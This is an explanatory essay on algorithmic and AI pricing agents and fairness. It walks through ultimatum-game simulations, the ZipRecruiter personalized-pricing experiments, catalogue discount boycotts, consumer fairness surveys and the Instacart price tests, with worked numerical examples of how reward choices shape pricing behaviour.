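The proposers so far have either made everyone the same offer or faced only one responder. In another of Zhong's experiments, the responder's minimum rotated between 40%, 50% and 60%. The proposer had no memory, so it could not follow the pattern and settled on offering 60%, keeping 40% each time. An agent that knew which minimum came next could have offered that amount and kept 50% on average.

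The same advantage appears in the population of four types. An agent that knows only the acceptance curve offers everyone one third, while an agent that recognizes each responder's type can offer each person the least they will accept.

| Dislike of being behind | Share of people | Same offer for everyone | Offer when the agent recognizes the type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 1/3 | Next to nothing |
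| 0.5 | 30% | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 30% | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 10% | 1/3 (refused) | 4/9 |
| Agent's average share | | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Responders' average share | | 0.30 | 0.22 |

The agent's new share is 0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × 3/4 + 0.3 × 2/3 + 0.1 × 5/9, or about 0.78. Of the extra 0.18, 0.10 comes from deals that used to fail and 0.08 from the responders' share. The responders who mind unfairness least lose the most, and the best offer now goes to those who mind it most.

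Every responder now accepts, but each is offered just enough to make accepting barely better than getting nothing. In Fehr and Schmidt's measure of satisfaction, which subtracts the dislike of being behind from the money, responders averaged 0.15 under the single offer and now average zero. Even those who receive 4/9 are no more satisfied than if they had refused. A manager who judged fairness by the number of refusals would miss this drop, because nobody refuses any more.

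This agent predicts spite perfectly but does not respect fairness. De Jong, Tuyls and Verbeeck (2008), in *Artificial agents learning human fairness*, ran simulations that separate predicting spite from respecting fairness. Their proposer learned to divide 100 units, with Fehr and Schmidt's formula as its reward. When the proposer only mildly disliked being ahead (*b* = 0.3), it kept about 72 units if the responder could refuse and all 100 if the responder could not. When it strongly disliked being ahead (*b* = 0.7), it kept only 50, even though the responder could not refuse.

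Each extra unit the proposer takes widens the gap between the players by two units, because the responder loses what the proposer gains. The extra unit therefore adds 1 to the proposer's reward and subtracts 2*b*, so it is worth taking only if *b* is below 0.5.

An agent that only predicts a fairness norm will break it whenever doing so doesn't lower its payoff. Better predictions won't make the agent respect the norm, and they may leave the people receiving its offers worse off, because it can more accurately identify who will accept a low one. To respect the norm even when nobody can refuse, the agent must have an objective that counts unfairness itself against an offer. *Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework* (2026), for example, gives its players fairness as a second goal alongside their own payoff.

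### What happens when people compare offers

The recognizing agent does well partly because its responders do not know what it offers anyone else. If they found out, inequity aversion would give them even more reason to accept, as long as they dislike only unequal outcomes. Suppose someone offered 1/3 learns that a neighbour accepted 4/9. Accepting leaves this person 1/9 behind the neighbour, while refusing leaves them 4/9 behind.

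Expectations can better explain a refusal. The simulated person in Nobandegani's study judges an offer against what they expected, and hearing about a neighbour's 4/9 offer could raise that expectation. Suppose everyone who learns of the 4/9 offer refuses anything less. If about a quarter of the people with lower offers find out, the recognizing agent earns less than the 0.60 it could get by offering everyone one third. If they all find out, it earns less than 0.06, because only the 10% who were offered 4/9 still accept.

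A more cautious agent could offer almost nothing to people who would accept it and a third of the money to everyone else. This would be more profitable than making everyone the same offer, as long as fewer than a third of the people given the low offer found out about the higher one and refused.

People may also learn that refusing low offers brings better ones. Someone willing to accept an offer of zero could refuse a few offers, be mistaken for the type that demands 4/9, and get 4/9 from then on. Song and colleagues modelled a similar process with AI proposers that know each receiver's minimum and offer half to those who demand it and 10% to the rest. Receivers who demanded half got better offers from these agents, so others copied them and high demands spread. When people almost always copied the higher earner, about eight such agents were enough to make both human groups fair, whereas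 it took 58 strict AI receivers to do the same.

The same kind of agent that extracts the most from people with fixed demands can therefore lead people to demand more. But this result was less robust than the one for AI agents with fixed behaviour, which produced near-universal fairness in about 88% of the model's settings, compared with about half for agents that tailored their offers. It also requires people to see who gets better offers and to change their own demands, and a shopper who sees only one price can do neither.

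### Refusals that the agent never counts

In all of these simulations, a refusal comes immediately and counts against the offer that caused it. Customers' refusals can escape a pricing agent in at least four ways:

- The refusal comes too late. The customer stops coming back after a sale that the agent has already counted as a success.
- The agent blames the wrong offer. A shopper who is still annoyed about an earlier price turns down a fair one. The agent counts this against the fair price, which now looks worse than it is.
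- The refusal falls on another product. A customer who feels cheated over eggs moves their prescriptions to another pharmacy. The egg-pricing agent's reward does not change.
- The training data contain no such refusals. Records from years of uniform prices include no reactions to unequal ones, and neither does a simulated customer unless its designers gave it neighbours.

Unseen refusals can change which offer the agent chooses. Suppose that half the people who object to an offer accept it at first and cancel later, and that the agent never records the cancellations. In the population of four types, it now records 65% of people accepting next to nothing and 95% accepting one third. It estimates that it will keep 0.65 of the sum on average with the tiny offer and 0.63 with the larger one, so it switches to offering next to nothing. After the cancellations, it keeps 0.30 on average, half of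 what it earned before switching.

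## ZipRecruiter's personalized price experiment

Simulated customers refuse a price only in the ways their designers anticipated. In 2015, the job site ZipRecruiter let two University of Chicago economists quote prices learned from data to real customers. *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (Dubé and Misra, 2022) describes the two resulting experiments.

ZipRecruiter is free for job seekers and charges employers a monthly subscription, which they can cancel at any time. The experiments covered its smaller customers, typically firms with fewer than 50 employees and one to three jobs to fill. Their standard price was $99 a month. Serving one more of them costs the company almost nothing, so the added revenue is nearly all profit.

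### Ten random prices

In the first experiment, 7,867 employers who had reached the payment page for the first time each saw one of ten prices, chosen at random. The table shows six of the ten prices, with revenue calculated from the rounded shares.

| Monthly price | Share who subscribed | Revenue per employer quoted |
|---|---|---|
| $19 | 36% | about $7 |
| $99 | 24% | about $24 |
| $199 | 18% | about $36 |
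| $249 | 17% | about $42 |
| $299 | 13% | about $39 |
| $399 | 11% | about $44 |

Doubling the price from $99 lost only a quarter of the subscribers. The highest price brought in the most revenue, though the sample was too small to show whether the best price was $249, $399 or higher. Subscribers left sooner at higher prices. Of those who joined at $99, 38% stayed for at least four months, compared with 27% at $249. The prices still ranked in much the same order when revenue was counted over four months instead of one.

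### From a registration form to a demand curve

Before seeing a price, each employer filled in a form so that ZipRecruiter could match it with candidates. Dubé and Misra used 12 of the answers, including the state, the type of company, the job category, the number of openings and whether the job came with health insurance. They coded these answers as 133 yes-or-no variables. They used no cookies or other tracking.

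The model gives each employer a demand curve:

chance of subscribing at price *p* = *e*^(*a* − *bp*) / (1 + *e*^(*a* − *bp*)).

Here *a* measures how attractive the service is to an employer apart from its price, and *b* measures how strongly a higher price deters the employer. Both depend on the 133 features, so the model has 266 feature weights to estimate. With fewer than 8,000 employers in the data, an ordinary fit would give weight to many coincidences. The researchers therefore used LASSO, a method that penalizes large weights and sets a weight to zero unless it improves the fit enough to justify the penalty.

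They also refitted the model 100 times, each time randomly giving some employers more weight than others. Each fit kept between 58 and 188 features. This produced 100 slightly different demand curves for every employer, and the spread between them shows how uncertain the estimate is.

### From a demand curve to a price

To set an employer's price, the software averages the 100 curves and picks the price with the highest expected revenue.

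As an invented example, suppose 60 small employers have *b* = 0.010, 40 large ones have *b* = 0.004, and *a* is zero for both. The best single price is about $200. Surplus here is the average over all employers of each kind, including those who don't subscribe.

| | Price | Chance of subscribing | Average surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small employers, single price | $200 | 12% | $13 |
| Large employers, single price | $200 | 31% | $93 |
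| Small employers, personalized | $128 | 22% | $25 |
| Large employers, personalized | $320 | 22% | $61 |

Personalized pricing raises the seller's revenue by 14%. It lowers the price for 60 of the 100 employers, but total consumer surplus falls by 12%. This is because the large employers had far more surplus to lose, and most of the small ones don't subscribe even at the lower price.

By the model's estimate, the best single price for ZipRecruiter's actual customers was $327. Personalized prices ranged from $126 to $6,292, with a median of $277, and 63% of employers would have paid less than $327.

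The highest of these prices are not very reliable. About a quarter exceeded $399, the most that anyone had been quoted, so those estimates depend on the assumed shape of the curve. In 6% of the estimates, the model implied that a higher price would make an employer more likely to subscribe, so the researchers replaced those values with a very weak negative response to price. A second method, based on neural networks, avoided this problem and led to similar overall conclusions.

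### What the second experiment tested

ZipRecruiter's managers would not charge more than $499, partly because they feared that higher prices would lose the company goodwill. With that cap in place, the second experiment ran for three weeks in October and November 2015 on a new set of employers. A quarter were to see $99, another quarter $249 and the rest a personalized price.

| Price quoted | Employers | Share who subscribed | Predicted revenue per employer | Actual revenue per employer |
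|---|---|---|---|---|
| $99 | 1,360 | 23% | $25.50 | $22.57 |
| $249 | 1,430 | 15% | $38.37 | $37.79 |
| Personalized, up to $499 | 2,485 | 15% | $41.05 | $41.59 |

The model's predictions for the two new pricing schemes were within 2% of the actual results, which is impressive because it was trained on different customers. But four fifths of the extra revenue came from raising the price from $99 to $249 for everyone. Personalizing prices added $3.80 per employer, or 10%, and the researchers estimated an 87% probability that it beat charging everyone $249. The field test is therefore much stronger evidence that ZipRecruiter had been charging too little than that it needed a different price for each customer.

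The study's best-known figures come from the model. The next table groups them by baseline. Only the 10% in the last row was measured.

| Change in pricing | Revenue | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|
| From $99 to $327 for everyone | +55% | about −31% |
| From $327 to personalized, no cap | +19% | −25% |
| From $327 to personalized, capped at $499 | +8% | −2% |
| From $249 to personalized, capped at $499 | +10% | −11% |

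People often quote a surplus loss of 23% instead of 25%. The 23% comes from the working paper, Dubé and Misra (2017), which also reports a 47% loss measured from the old $99 price. Together, those two figures imply the 31% in the first row. Switching to a more profitable single price would therefore have cost employers more than personalizing it afterwards.

The cap eliminates more than half of the profit from personalizing prices, but also nearly all of the loss to buyers, because that loss falls mainly on the minority charged the highest prices. The pricing model did not include goodwill, so the managers had to account for it themselves.

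### Who gained, and compared with what

Small companies hiring part-time staff were the most likely to get a price below $327, while those offering full-time jobs with generous benefits were the most likely to pay more. Someone who cares more about surplus when it goes to employers with little might therefore approve of the scheme even though the total falls. Dubé and Misra checked this by replacing the ordinary average with two others that give more weight to those with the least. Uncapped personalized pricing then looked 1% better than the $327 price on one measure and 39% better on the other.

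However, $327 had never been the standard price. ZipRecruiter raised its price to $249 soon after the first experiment and still used that as its base price in 2021. The median personalized price was $277, so more than half of the employers in the first sample would have paid more than $249, and all of them would have paid more than $99. The claim that most customers benefit is true only when personalized pricing is compared with the single price that maximizes profit.

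Restricting the data does not reliably protect buyers either. Dubé and Misra simulated 62 ways of limiting which groups of answers the software could use. All of them left employers as a whole worse off than a single price of $327, and some restrictions made the loss larger. For example, pricing on job benefits alone was worse for employers than also using the type of company and the number of openings. This complicates the FTC's view that consumers are less likely to benefit as personalized pricing grows more sophisticated. It also means a privacy rule could raise prices for some customers by removing information that would have lowered them.

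### Evidence from DVDs and taxis

The economist Benjamin Shiller estimated what Netflix could have earned from personalized prices in 2006, when it rented out DVDs by post. *Personalized Price Discrimination Using Big Data* (Shiller, 2016) used records of 61,312 computer users and their visits to 4,788 websites. People who visited Amazon or Wikipedia, for instance, would have faced higher prices. The published version (Shiller, 2020) found that setting prices using browsing histories would have raised profit by 13%, compared with 0.25% using demographics alone. The 2016 version estimated that consumer surplus would have fallen by 1.8% and that some people would have paid nearly double what others paid.

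Netflix had not varied its prices, so Shiller had to estimate how people would react to a change by assuming that the company already charged the most profitable price. ZipRecruiter was charging less than a third of its most profitable single price, which shows how wrong that assumption can be. Its customers' answers were also far more useful than Shiller's demographics, probably because a description of a vacancy indicates a good deal about what filling it is worth.

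In *Personalized Pricing and the Value of Time*, Buchholz, Doval and colleagues (2025) had better data on individuals. They studied Liftago, a taxi app in Prague on which drivers bid for each trip and riders choose between offers with different prices and waiting times. From 1.9 million requests, they estimated how sensitive individual riders were to price and waiting time. They then simulated what would happen if the platform set the prices itself, using trips on the most popular route in the evening.

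Most of the harm came before any personalization. When the simulated platform replaced the auction with its own prices but ignored riders' individual preferences, consumer surplus fell by 33% and drivers' profits by 76%. Personalizing the prices lowered consumer surplus by another 2%, although 62.5% of riders gained. Surplus nearly tripled for the riders most sensitive to price and waiting, and halved for the least sensitive. As at ZipRecruiter, personalized pricing looks fairly harmless if the seller was already using its full power over prices, but much worse when compared with what customers had before that.

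The simulation also included a simpler scheme in which everyone could pay more for a faster pickup. This raised consumer surplus by nearly 2% compared with the platform's other impersonal prices, but it added less than 1% to the platform's profit. Full personalization added 8%.

Newer field evidence is scarce. Elmachtoub, Kim and Tan (2026), in *Learning Fair Demand Models*, cite a 2026 field experiment by Quan and colleagues in which more consumer data led to more price discrimination and regulation reduced it. That shows rules can change sellers' behaviour, but not whether buyers end up better off. Sales records from an ordinary market may not settle that question. *Price Discrimination and Revealed Consumer Welfare* (2026) proves that when a seller moves from one price to many, market data determine the change in consumer surplus only to within a range. To get a single number, an outsider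 must add assumptions about demand or persuade the company to randomize its prices.

### When rivals have the data too

Dubé and Misra treated ZipRecruiter as a monopolist. Its managers expected no response from other job sites, since the experiment only raised prices above $99 and was unlikely to start a price war. In other markets, competition could reverse the result.

Suppose an employer values one job site at $300 and another at $280, and serving the employer costs neither site anything. If both sites know this, the second will cut its price for that employer towards zero, and the first can then charge no more than about $20. A site that had to charge everyone the same price would be more reluctant to make such a cut, because it would lose revenue from its loyal customers. But if the employer would never consider the second site, the first site can use the data to charge closer to $300.

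In *Personalized Pricing and Competition*, Rhodes and Zhou (2024) show that personalized pricing lowers profits and benefits consumers when most potential customers buy from one of the competing firms, and has the opposite effect when few do. Consumers can be worse off when only some firms have the data than when all or none do, so an early lead in data may be more harmful than widespread use.

Rivals with data may still compete weakly if they buy similar software. In a model with two firms, *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (2025) proves that consumer welfare falls as the firms' algorithms become more alike, because the firms more often set the same price.

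### The case for personalized prices

CCIA, a lobby group for computer and communications companies, cites the ZipRecruiter study in defence of personalized pricing. It argues that sellers never know exactly what anyone would pay, and that in practice personalized pricing looks like a discount for price-sensitive customers, who often have lower incomes. The first claim fits the evidence, since even with software that used all the answers on the form, ZipRecruiter would have earned only 30% of what it could have earned by knowing the most each employer would pay.

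The evidence that personalized prices let more people buy is weaker. The model predicted that 12% of employers would subscribe, whether the price was $327 for everyone or personalized without a cap, so lower prices for some employers only made up for the customers lost to higher prices. With a cap, the predicted share rose to 13%. Liftago's simulated platform completed 7% more rides with personalized prices than without them, but 19% fewer than under the original auction.

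The Sling, a competition policy website, objects that people gain nothing from access if they pay the most they are willing to, like the $4 buyer in the three-buyer example. That is true of perfect personalization, but ZipRecruiter's prices left employers with about three quarters of the surplus they would have had at $327. The better objection is that the discounts come with large increases for other people, and that sellers have no reason to adopt the version that is best for buyers. ZipRecruiter's managers chose to cap prices, and Dubé and Misra don't claim that other companies would do the same.

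### What the employers did not know

ZipRecruiter did not publish its prices, and an employer had to complete the form to get a quote. The researchers expected most customers never to learn that prices differed. The experiment therefore measured how employers respond to a price when they have no reason to compare it with anyone else's. Some might have refused the price they accepted if they had known that a competitor paid half as much.

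They might also have changed their answers. Dubé and Misra thought this unlikely, because a false description of the job would bring in the wrong candidates and nobody could easily guess which answers lowered the price. Other sellers' prices may be easier to manipulate. Porat (2026), in *Behavior-Based Price Discrimination and Data Protection in the Age of Algorithms*, notes that when prices depend on past purchases, people can change what they buy to influence what they pay later. Shiller thinks browsing data are safer for the seller, since few people would change thousands of habits for one cheaper subscription.

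In *Discreet Personalized Pricing*, Shiller (2022) describes how a seller worried about a backlash could conceal personalized pricing by tailoring the posted price to whoever is arriving but changing it only occasionally, so that it looks like dynamic pricing. He adds that pricing algorithms might end up doing this without anyone intending it.

The experiment provides the least evidence about loyalty. The revenue figures for personalized prices cover only the first month. The four-month retention data come from the first experiment, where prices were random, so they cannot show whether people leave because a company has personalized their price. The data also don't distinguish employers who left because they had filled the job from those who left because they were annoyed. Dubé and Misra warn that resentment could make customers more sensitive to price in the long run, especially in consumer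 markets, where people are less used to individually negotiated prices than businesses are.

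## A retailer's discount experiment and the cost of angering customers

A mail-order retailer's experiment measured what customers do in the long run after learning that others paid less, which the ZipRecruiter experiment could not show. In *Price Stickiness and Customer Antagonism*, Anderson and Simester (2010) followed more than 50,000 customers for 28 months to see how people behave when they buy a product and later find the same retailer selling it for less. Nobody's price depended on personal data, so the results reflect customers' reactions to the price difference and not any dislike of profiling.

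### Two versions of one catalogue

The retailer mailed each customer one of two versions of a catalogue with 86 products. Both versions discounted the same 36 products, by an average of 34% in one and 62% in the other, according to *How To Anger Your Best Customers* (Roberto, 2012). Anderson and Simester seem to have described the same test earlier, in *Long-Run Effects of Promotion Depth on New Versus Established Customers* (2004), since the products, discounts and duration all match. They report that the firm assigned customers at random, sending the shallow discounts to 37,758 people and the deep ones to 18,708. The 36 products normally cost $204 on average, but $134 with the shallow discounts and $77 with the deep ones. Both groups received the same catalogues afterwards.

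The best-known result is that customers who had recently paid more for one of the discounted products placed 14.8% fewer orders over 28 months if they saw the deep discounts than if they saw the shallow ones. Both groups saw something they owned at a lower price, so this figure measures the effect of a wider price gap, not the full effect of holding a sale. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) compares it with the 19% profit gain estimated for ZipRecruiter. Better data can help a seller earn more now, but its later earnings can fall if customers see that they paid more than the current price.

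Time magazine reports that 34% of the customers who received the deep discounts ordered nothing afterwards, compared with 27% of the others. The share who kept ordering was almost 10% lower (66% instead of 73%), and those who remained placed about 6% fewer orders each. People who stopped buying accounted for nearly two thirds of the lost orders, which fits Anderson and Simester's description of an apparent boycott.

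The boycott spread to other products the firm sold. It was strongest among the firm's most valuable customers (those who had bought most recently and at the highest prices), and average revenue from them fell by more than $90. Anderson and Simester estimated that the firm lost about $155,000 in profit in total. They found similar results at a second firm in a different product category.

A deep discount might reduce later orders for reasons other than resentment. Some shoppers see a large discount as a sign of poor quality, Time suggests, and customers may also stock up during a sale. In the 2004 paper, people who bought from the deep-discount catalogue later bought 10% fewer units than those who bought from the other version. The researchers found evidence that customers had stocked up and that the deeper sale had attracted people who valued the products less. In 2010 they reported that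 they had ruled out other explanations for the boycott. Resentment would explain why the effect was largest among people who had recently paid the most, although those customers may also care the most about quality.

New customers, who had no earlier purchase to regret, reacted the opposite way. In two related tests from the 2004 paper, people who made their first purchase from a deep-discount catalogue bought more from the firm later.

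A third study by the same pair, *Does Demand Fall When Customers Perceive That Prices Are Unfair* (Anderson and Simester, 2008), examined a catalogue firm that charged more for larger sizes of women's clothing. Women who needed those sizes reacted badly, apparently because they thought the premium unfair, and gross profit fell by 6–8%. This is closer to personalized pricing because the higher price depended on a characteristic that buyers could not easily change.

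### What customers feel entitled to

Eyster, Madarasz and Michaillat note that managers who hold back from changing prices often explain that customers balk at prices they consider unfair. In *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking* (1986), Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler used telephone surveys in Toronto and Vancouver to find out which prices people consider unfair. In their most famous question, a hardware store has been selling snow shovels for $15 and raises the price to $20 the morning after a large snowstorm. Of those asked, 82% called this unfair.

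Their explanation is that customers feel entitled to a reference price, often the one they are used to, and also think the seller is entitled to its usual profit. In this view, a seller may raise the price to protect that profit, but not to take advantage of customers who need the product more than usual. In another question, a shortage forces a grocer to pay 30 cents more for each head of lettuce, and the grocer raises the price by 30 cents. The increase was acceptable to 79% of respondents.

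Suppose the shovels cost the store $10 each, so that it earns $5 on each sale. If the wholesale price rose to $15, the store would have to charge $20 to keep earning $5. If it charged $20 after a snowstorm, with the wholesale price still at $10, its profit on each shovel would double to $10. A pricing agent with only price and sales data cannot distinguish these cases, but customers judge them very differently.

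In the survey question most like personalized pricing, a landlord learns that a tenant has taken a job close to the house and is therefore unlikely to move. The landlord then raises the rent $40 a month more than planned. Of the people asked, 91% objected, a larger share than in the snow shovel question.

The theory needs an extra step to explain the catalogue experiment, because a sale doesn't raise anybody's price. Someone who paid $200 for a product may have thought that price was normal until the catalogue offered it for $77. If $77 becomes the reference price, the earlier purchase looks like a loss of $123. In the version with shallow discounts, where the product costs $134, the apparent loss is $66.

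### Who objects to a personalized price

People might also object to how a seller chose their price, even if the price is good. One possible reason is reactance, the urge to resist a threat to one's freedom. The psychologist Jack Brehm, who proposed the theory in 1966, argued that this urge grows with the importance of the freedom and the size of the threat, and that it can lead people to do what someone is discouraging them from doing.

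A shopper might value the freedom to buy on the same terms as everyone else, or to browse without a seller profiling them. Shoppers who get a discount have been profiled too, so they should object if people dislike profiling itself, but not if people only mind paying more than others.

In *Behavioral Constraints on Pricing*, Leibbrandt (2016) ran a laboratory experiment that helps separate these possibilities. Each participant received $28 and bid in auctions for ten real products. The highest bidder would pay the second-highest bid, so the best strategy was to bid what a product was worth to them. Leibbrandt then put participants into groups of two customers and either one seller or two competing sellers. Sellers saw how much each customer had bid, quoted each of them a price and earned a commission on any sale. Some customers saw only their own price, while others also saw what the other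 customer would pay.

Customers who saw that they were paying more than others bought less often, even when the price was no higher than their own bid. Those who saw that they were paying less bought more often, sometimes at prices above their bid. Even when customers could choose between two sellers, they did not favour the one who charged everybody the same.

This result counts against the idea that profiling puts everyone off. It also fits poorly with simple inequity aversion, which gives people no reason to refuse a worthwhile purchase because someone else got a better price. Leibbrandt concludes that people use the other customer's price as a reference point. But the experiment measured purchases, and a person can take a discount while disapproving of how the seller chose it. Participants also placed their bids before they knew that sellers would see them, and nobody complained, though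 shoppers may react differently to a company that tracks them for months.

Sellers could exploit the way customers respond to paying less than others. Someone who would refuse a jacket at $60 might buy it after seeing that another shopper has to pay $80. An agent that learned this could raise sales by displaying high prices that few people pay.

Disclosure did not reassure the customers who paid more, but sellers charged different prices significantly less often when they knew that customers would see both prices. Some sellers avoided charging different prices even when customers could not compare them, though this was less common when the customers' bids were far apart. Leibbrandt cites a real case in which Amazon stopped charging different prices for the same DVDs after customers found out and complained online.

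This restraint did not help everyone, because sellers often overcharged the customer who valued the product less to avoid annoying the one who valued it more. Suppose one customer values a product at $20 and the other at $8. If there is more than a 40% chance that the first customer would refuse to pay $20 after seeing the $8 price, the seller earns more by quoting $20 to both, even though the second customer won't buy.

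A stated reason may help if it is about costs, as it was for the lettuce. A company that admitted charging more because a customer seemed unlikely to leave would be giving the same kind of reason as the landlord. Customers also have to believe the explanation. In Xie's model, where software buys on people's behalf, the right evidence depends on what the buyer doubts. The seller can justify a high price by proving that its data indicate a high value, or rule out exploitation by proving that it followed a rule limiting its own share. Xie derives these results mathematically and does not test them on shoppers.

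### What a 30-day test would miss

The deep-discount catalogue looked like a success at first. In the 2004 figures, 3.2% of the customers who received it bought something, compared with 2.0% for the shallow discounts, and those buyers bought more units each. At the average prices, that works out to sales of about $5,400 per thousand customers, compared with $4,000. The deep discounts also brought in more immediate profit if a unit cost the firm less than about $38. But customers typically ordered only once every 48 weeks, so most of those who had decided never to return would not have been due to order again within 30 days.

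Suppose a customer would bring in $100 of profit over 28 months. A price change earns an extra $10 now but annoys the customer, who then brings in 14.8% less. The company loses $14.80 of that profit, so it ends up $4.80 worse off. The table shows the result after different lengths of time, assuming the loss builds up evenly.

| Length of test | Immediate gain | Profit lost so far | Measured result |
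|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $10.00 | $0.53 | +$9.47 |
| 12 months | $10.00 | $6.34 | +$3.66 |
| 19 months | $10.00 | $10.04 | −$0.04 |
| 28 months | $10.00 | $14.80 | −$4.80 |

Even a year-long test would favour the change. The example assumes that profit falls by the same percentage as orders and that every customer reacts this way. If fewer than about two thirds of customers reacted this way, the change would still be profitable.

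An agent that runs a new test every month may never discover the mistake. Once the company adopts a change for everybody, the customers whom the change angered are in both halves of the next test. The company earns less from both halves than it would have, and the agent can't find the cause by comparing them.

Anderson and Simester also conclude that a firm relying on short tests will set prices too low for established customers, whose later orders fall after a deep discount, and too high for new customers, whose later orders rise.

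### Changing what the software maximizes

The most direct solution is to reward the agent for profit over 28 months instead of 30 days. In the example, it would then reject the change. But the company would have to wait more than two years for each result, and by then its products and competitors may have changed. The company could instead predict the long-term result from early signs, such as missed orders, but it would first need data on how customers behave after similar price changes.

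In Xie's model, the agent keeps a running measure of how far the relationship has deteriorated. This measure rises whenever the seller quotes more than the buyer's limit, even if the buyer refuses, and then fades over time. A seller that plans ahead prices less aggressively, especially if it expects many sales to the same buyer. In a second model, from *When Trade Produces Knowledge* (Xie, 2026), lost sales also deprive the seller of information about how well its product suits people, so an aggressive seller learns more slowly. Neither mechanism gives a shop much reason to avoid overcharging a customer who will never return, such as a tourist.

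Tracking individual customers lets the agent avoid the people most likely to be angry. Suppose 50 of 100 customers recently paid more for the product. Making the price change for everyone earns $1,000 now and loses $740 later, a net gain of $260. Making it only for the other 50 earns $500. But if the change is a discount, the company is hiding its best price from its most loyal customers. They will have a stronger grievance if they find out, and the $500 estimate doesn't include that risk.

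The company could also subtract a penalty for unfairness from the agent's reward:

reward = profit now − *w* × (price the customer paid before − price the customer sees now).

The penalty applies only when the new price is lower, and *w* is how much the company would give up to avoid each dollar of the gap. In the catalogue experiment, the gap was on average $57 wider with deep discounts than with shallow ones. If the $10 gain in the example came from a change of that size, any *w* above about 18 cents would stop the agent from making the change. At a *w* of 26 cents, the penalty would match the full loss of $14.80.

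This gives the right answer after 30 days, but only if someone has already chosen a sensible value for *w*. A value based on established customers would be wrong for new ones, who responded well to deep discounts. The company must also decide what the penalty is for, because *w* should be zero for customers who cannot leave if it only stands in for lost sales, but should apply to them too if it represents unfairness itself.

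Other fairness terms compare groups of customers. Elmachtoub and colleagues study a seller that limits the difference between two groups, either in the prices they pay or in how many of them buy. The seller can impose this limit when it estimates demand or when it chooses prices. If the groups are about the same size and have paid similar prices in the past, a small push towards equal prices helps consumers more at the estimation stage, while a small push towards equal purchases helps them more at the pricing stage. The seller could instead make its demand estimates equally accurate for both groups. It can do this in two ways, which have opposite effects on consumers, and if it picks one at random, consumers lose on average at first.

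None of these rules would have prevented the boycott. The retailer could have treated all groups equally by sending everyone the deep-discount catalogue and still have angered the people who had bought at the old price.

### Customers who adapt and customers who cannot leave

Resentment does not always last. In *Reference-Dependent Pricing*, Xu (2026) raised prices by 3% or 6% at 451 of 818 fresh-food vending-machine locations and left the rest unchanged. At the first machines with a 3% increase, visits dropped sharply, then recovered over the following months. Visitors remained somewhat less likely to buy, but by the end, total sales were not detectably different from those at machines with the old prices. A 30-day test would have exaggerated the harm, which is the opposite of the error in the catalogue example.

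After three to six months, Xu temporarily cut prices to the same level at machines in all three groups. People used to higher prices bought more, and a 10% higher reference price raised revenue by 1–3%. The difference disappeared after about a month, probably because people got used to the discount.

Xu used these results to simulate different pricing strategies. A company that took reference prices into account earned about 28% more than one that kept the prices it had chosen with a standard price test. Three quarters of this gain came from a better estimate of demand, and the rest from timing price changes well. A company that used the flawed estimate to optimize its prices further earned about 30% less than if it had left them alone.

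The vending-machine customers had less reason to feel cheated than the catalogue customers. The increases were small, on items costing about $7.75, and 98% of customers only ever saw one price level, so few could discover that others were paying less. The machines also had little competition nearby.

Customers may prefer prices that vary. *Price Variation Antagonism and Firm Pricing Policies* examines a firm that experimented with how strongly its prices responded to demand. At the same average price, demand was higher when prices varied more, which suggests that customers' anger at the variation had at most a minor effect. Customers who can choose when to buy can buy when prices are low.

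Airline passengers and ride-hailing customers have had years to get used to changing fares. They know that the person in the next seat may have paid less, and they can often save money by booking earlier or waiting. Leibbrandt adds that a ticket bought months ahead may not be the same product as one bought days before the flight. Kahneman and colleagues wrote that terms which seem unfair at first can eventually become the reference people use to judge fairness. But a passenger who accepts that fares rise before departure may still object to a fare based on their browsing history.

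People may also resent a price and pay it anyway. In another of Kahneman and colleagues' questions, a grocery chain charges 5% more in the one community where it has no competitors, although its costs there are no higher. Of the people they asked, 76% called this unfair, but residents of such a town would have little choice but to pay. Similarly, the landlord raised the rent on the tenant with the new job because that tenant was unlikely to move. Software that measures resentment by counting how many people leave would therefore detect the least resentment in the cases people objected to most.

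## Instacart's price tests and Delta's AI fares

The catalogue customers could see that they had paid more than the current price, but people shopping in an app usually can't see what anyone else is paying unless somebody arranges a comparison. In September 2025, three American organizations compared the prices shown to different Instacart shoppers: the economic think tank Groundwork Collaborative, the consumer organization Consumer Reports and the nonprofit news outlet More Perfect Union. Instacart, a grocery delivery platform, had handled nearly 300 million orders in 2024. Thirteen days after the organizations published their results, it ended the program behind the price differences. Delta Air Lines had faced a similar outcry that summer over its plan to price more fares with AI, although nobody had shown that two passengers searching at the same moment saw different fares.

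### Same store, same minute

Instacart bought Eversight, a maker of price-testing software, in 2022. It told retailers that the software could raise their sales by 1–3% and that shoppers would not know they were in an experiment, because only a few of the prices they saw would change, and only slightly. Retailers could use the service from 2023, according to Fortune's *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025).

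To detect the tests, the researchers had volunteers shop for the same things at the same time. In four of the five sessions, volunteers joined a video call, selected the same store in the app, added the same 18 to 20 items to their carts and sent in screenshots of the prices without paying. For the fifth, they met in a conference room in Washington, D.C., to rule out location as the cause of price differences. The results looked the same as in the other sessions. The sessions covered three Safeway and two Target stores in Washington, D.C., Seattle, Saint Paul and North Canton, Ohio.

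Of the 437 participants, 193 sent in usable screenshots. The researchers found that 74% of the items had more than one price, and some had as many as five. Where prices differed, the highest was on average 13% above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23%. The table shows the totals the researchers reported for each basket.

| Store | Lowest total | Highest total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeway, Seattle | $114.34 | $123.93 | 8.4% |
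| Target, North Canton | $84.43 | $90.47 | 7.2% |
| Target, Saint Paul | $81.24 | $86.78 | 6.8% |
| Safeway, Washington (first store) | $105.08 | $109.80 | 4.5% |
| Safeway, Washington (second store) | $116.40 | $121.60 | 4.5% |

In Saint Paul, nearly all the shoppers fell into one of seven groups, and everyone in a group saw the same price for each item. Price changes during the session would not produce this pattern, so the software had probably assigned each shopper to a group. A group could see low prices on some items and high prices on others. One shopper with the lowest total in a session saw the highest prices for peanut butter and carrots.

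The study could not show what each item would have cost without a test. At the Seattle Safeway, 62% of shoppers saw Wheat Thins crackers at $4.89, the highest of four prices, and 8% saw them at $3.99. If the standard price was $4.89, the test gave the other 38% a discount, but if it was $3.99, the test overcharged almost everyone. Instacart said that most customers see the standard price, which fits a standard price of $4.89, but it did not give each item's standard price.

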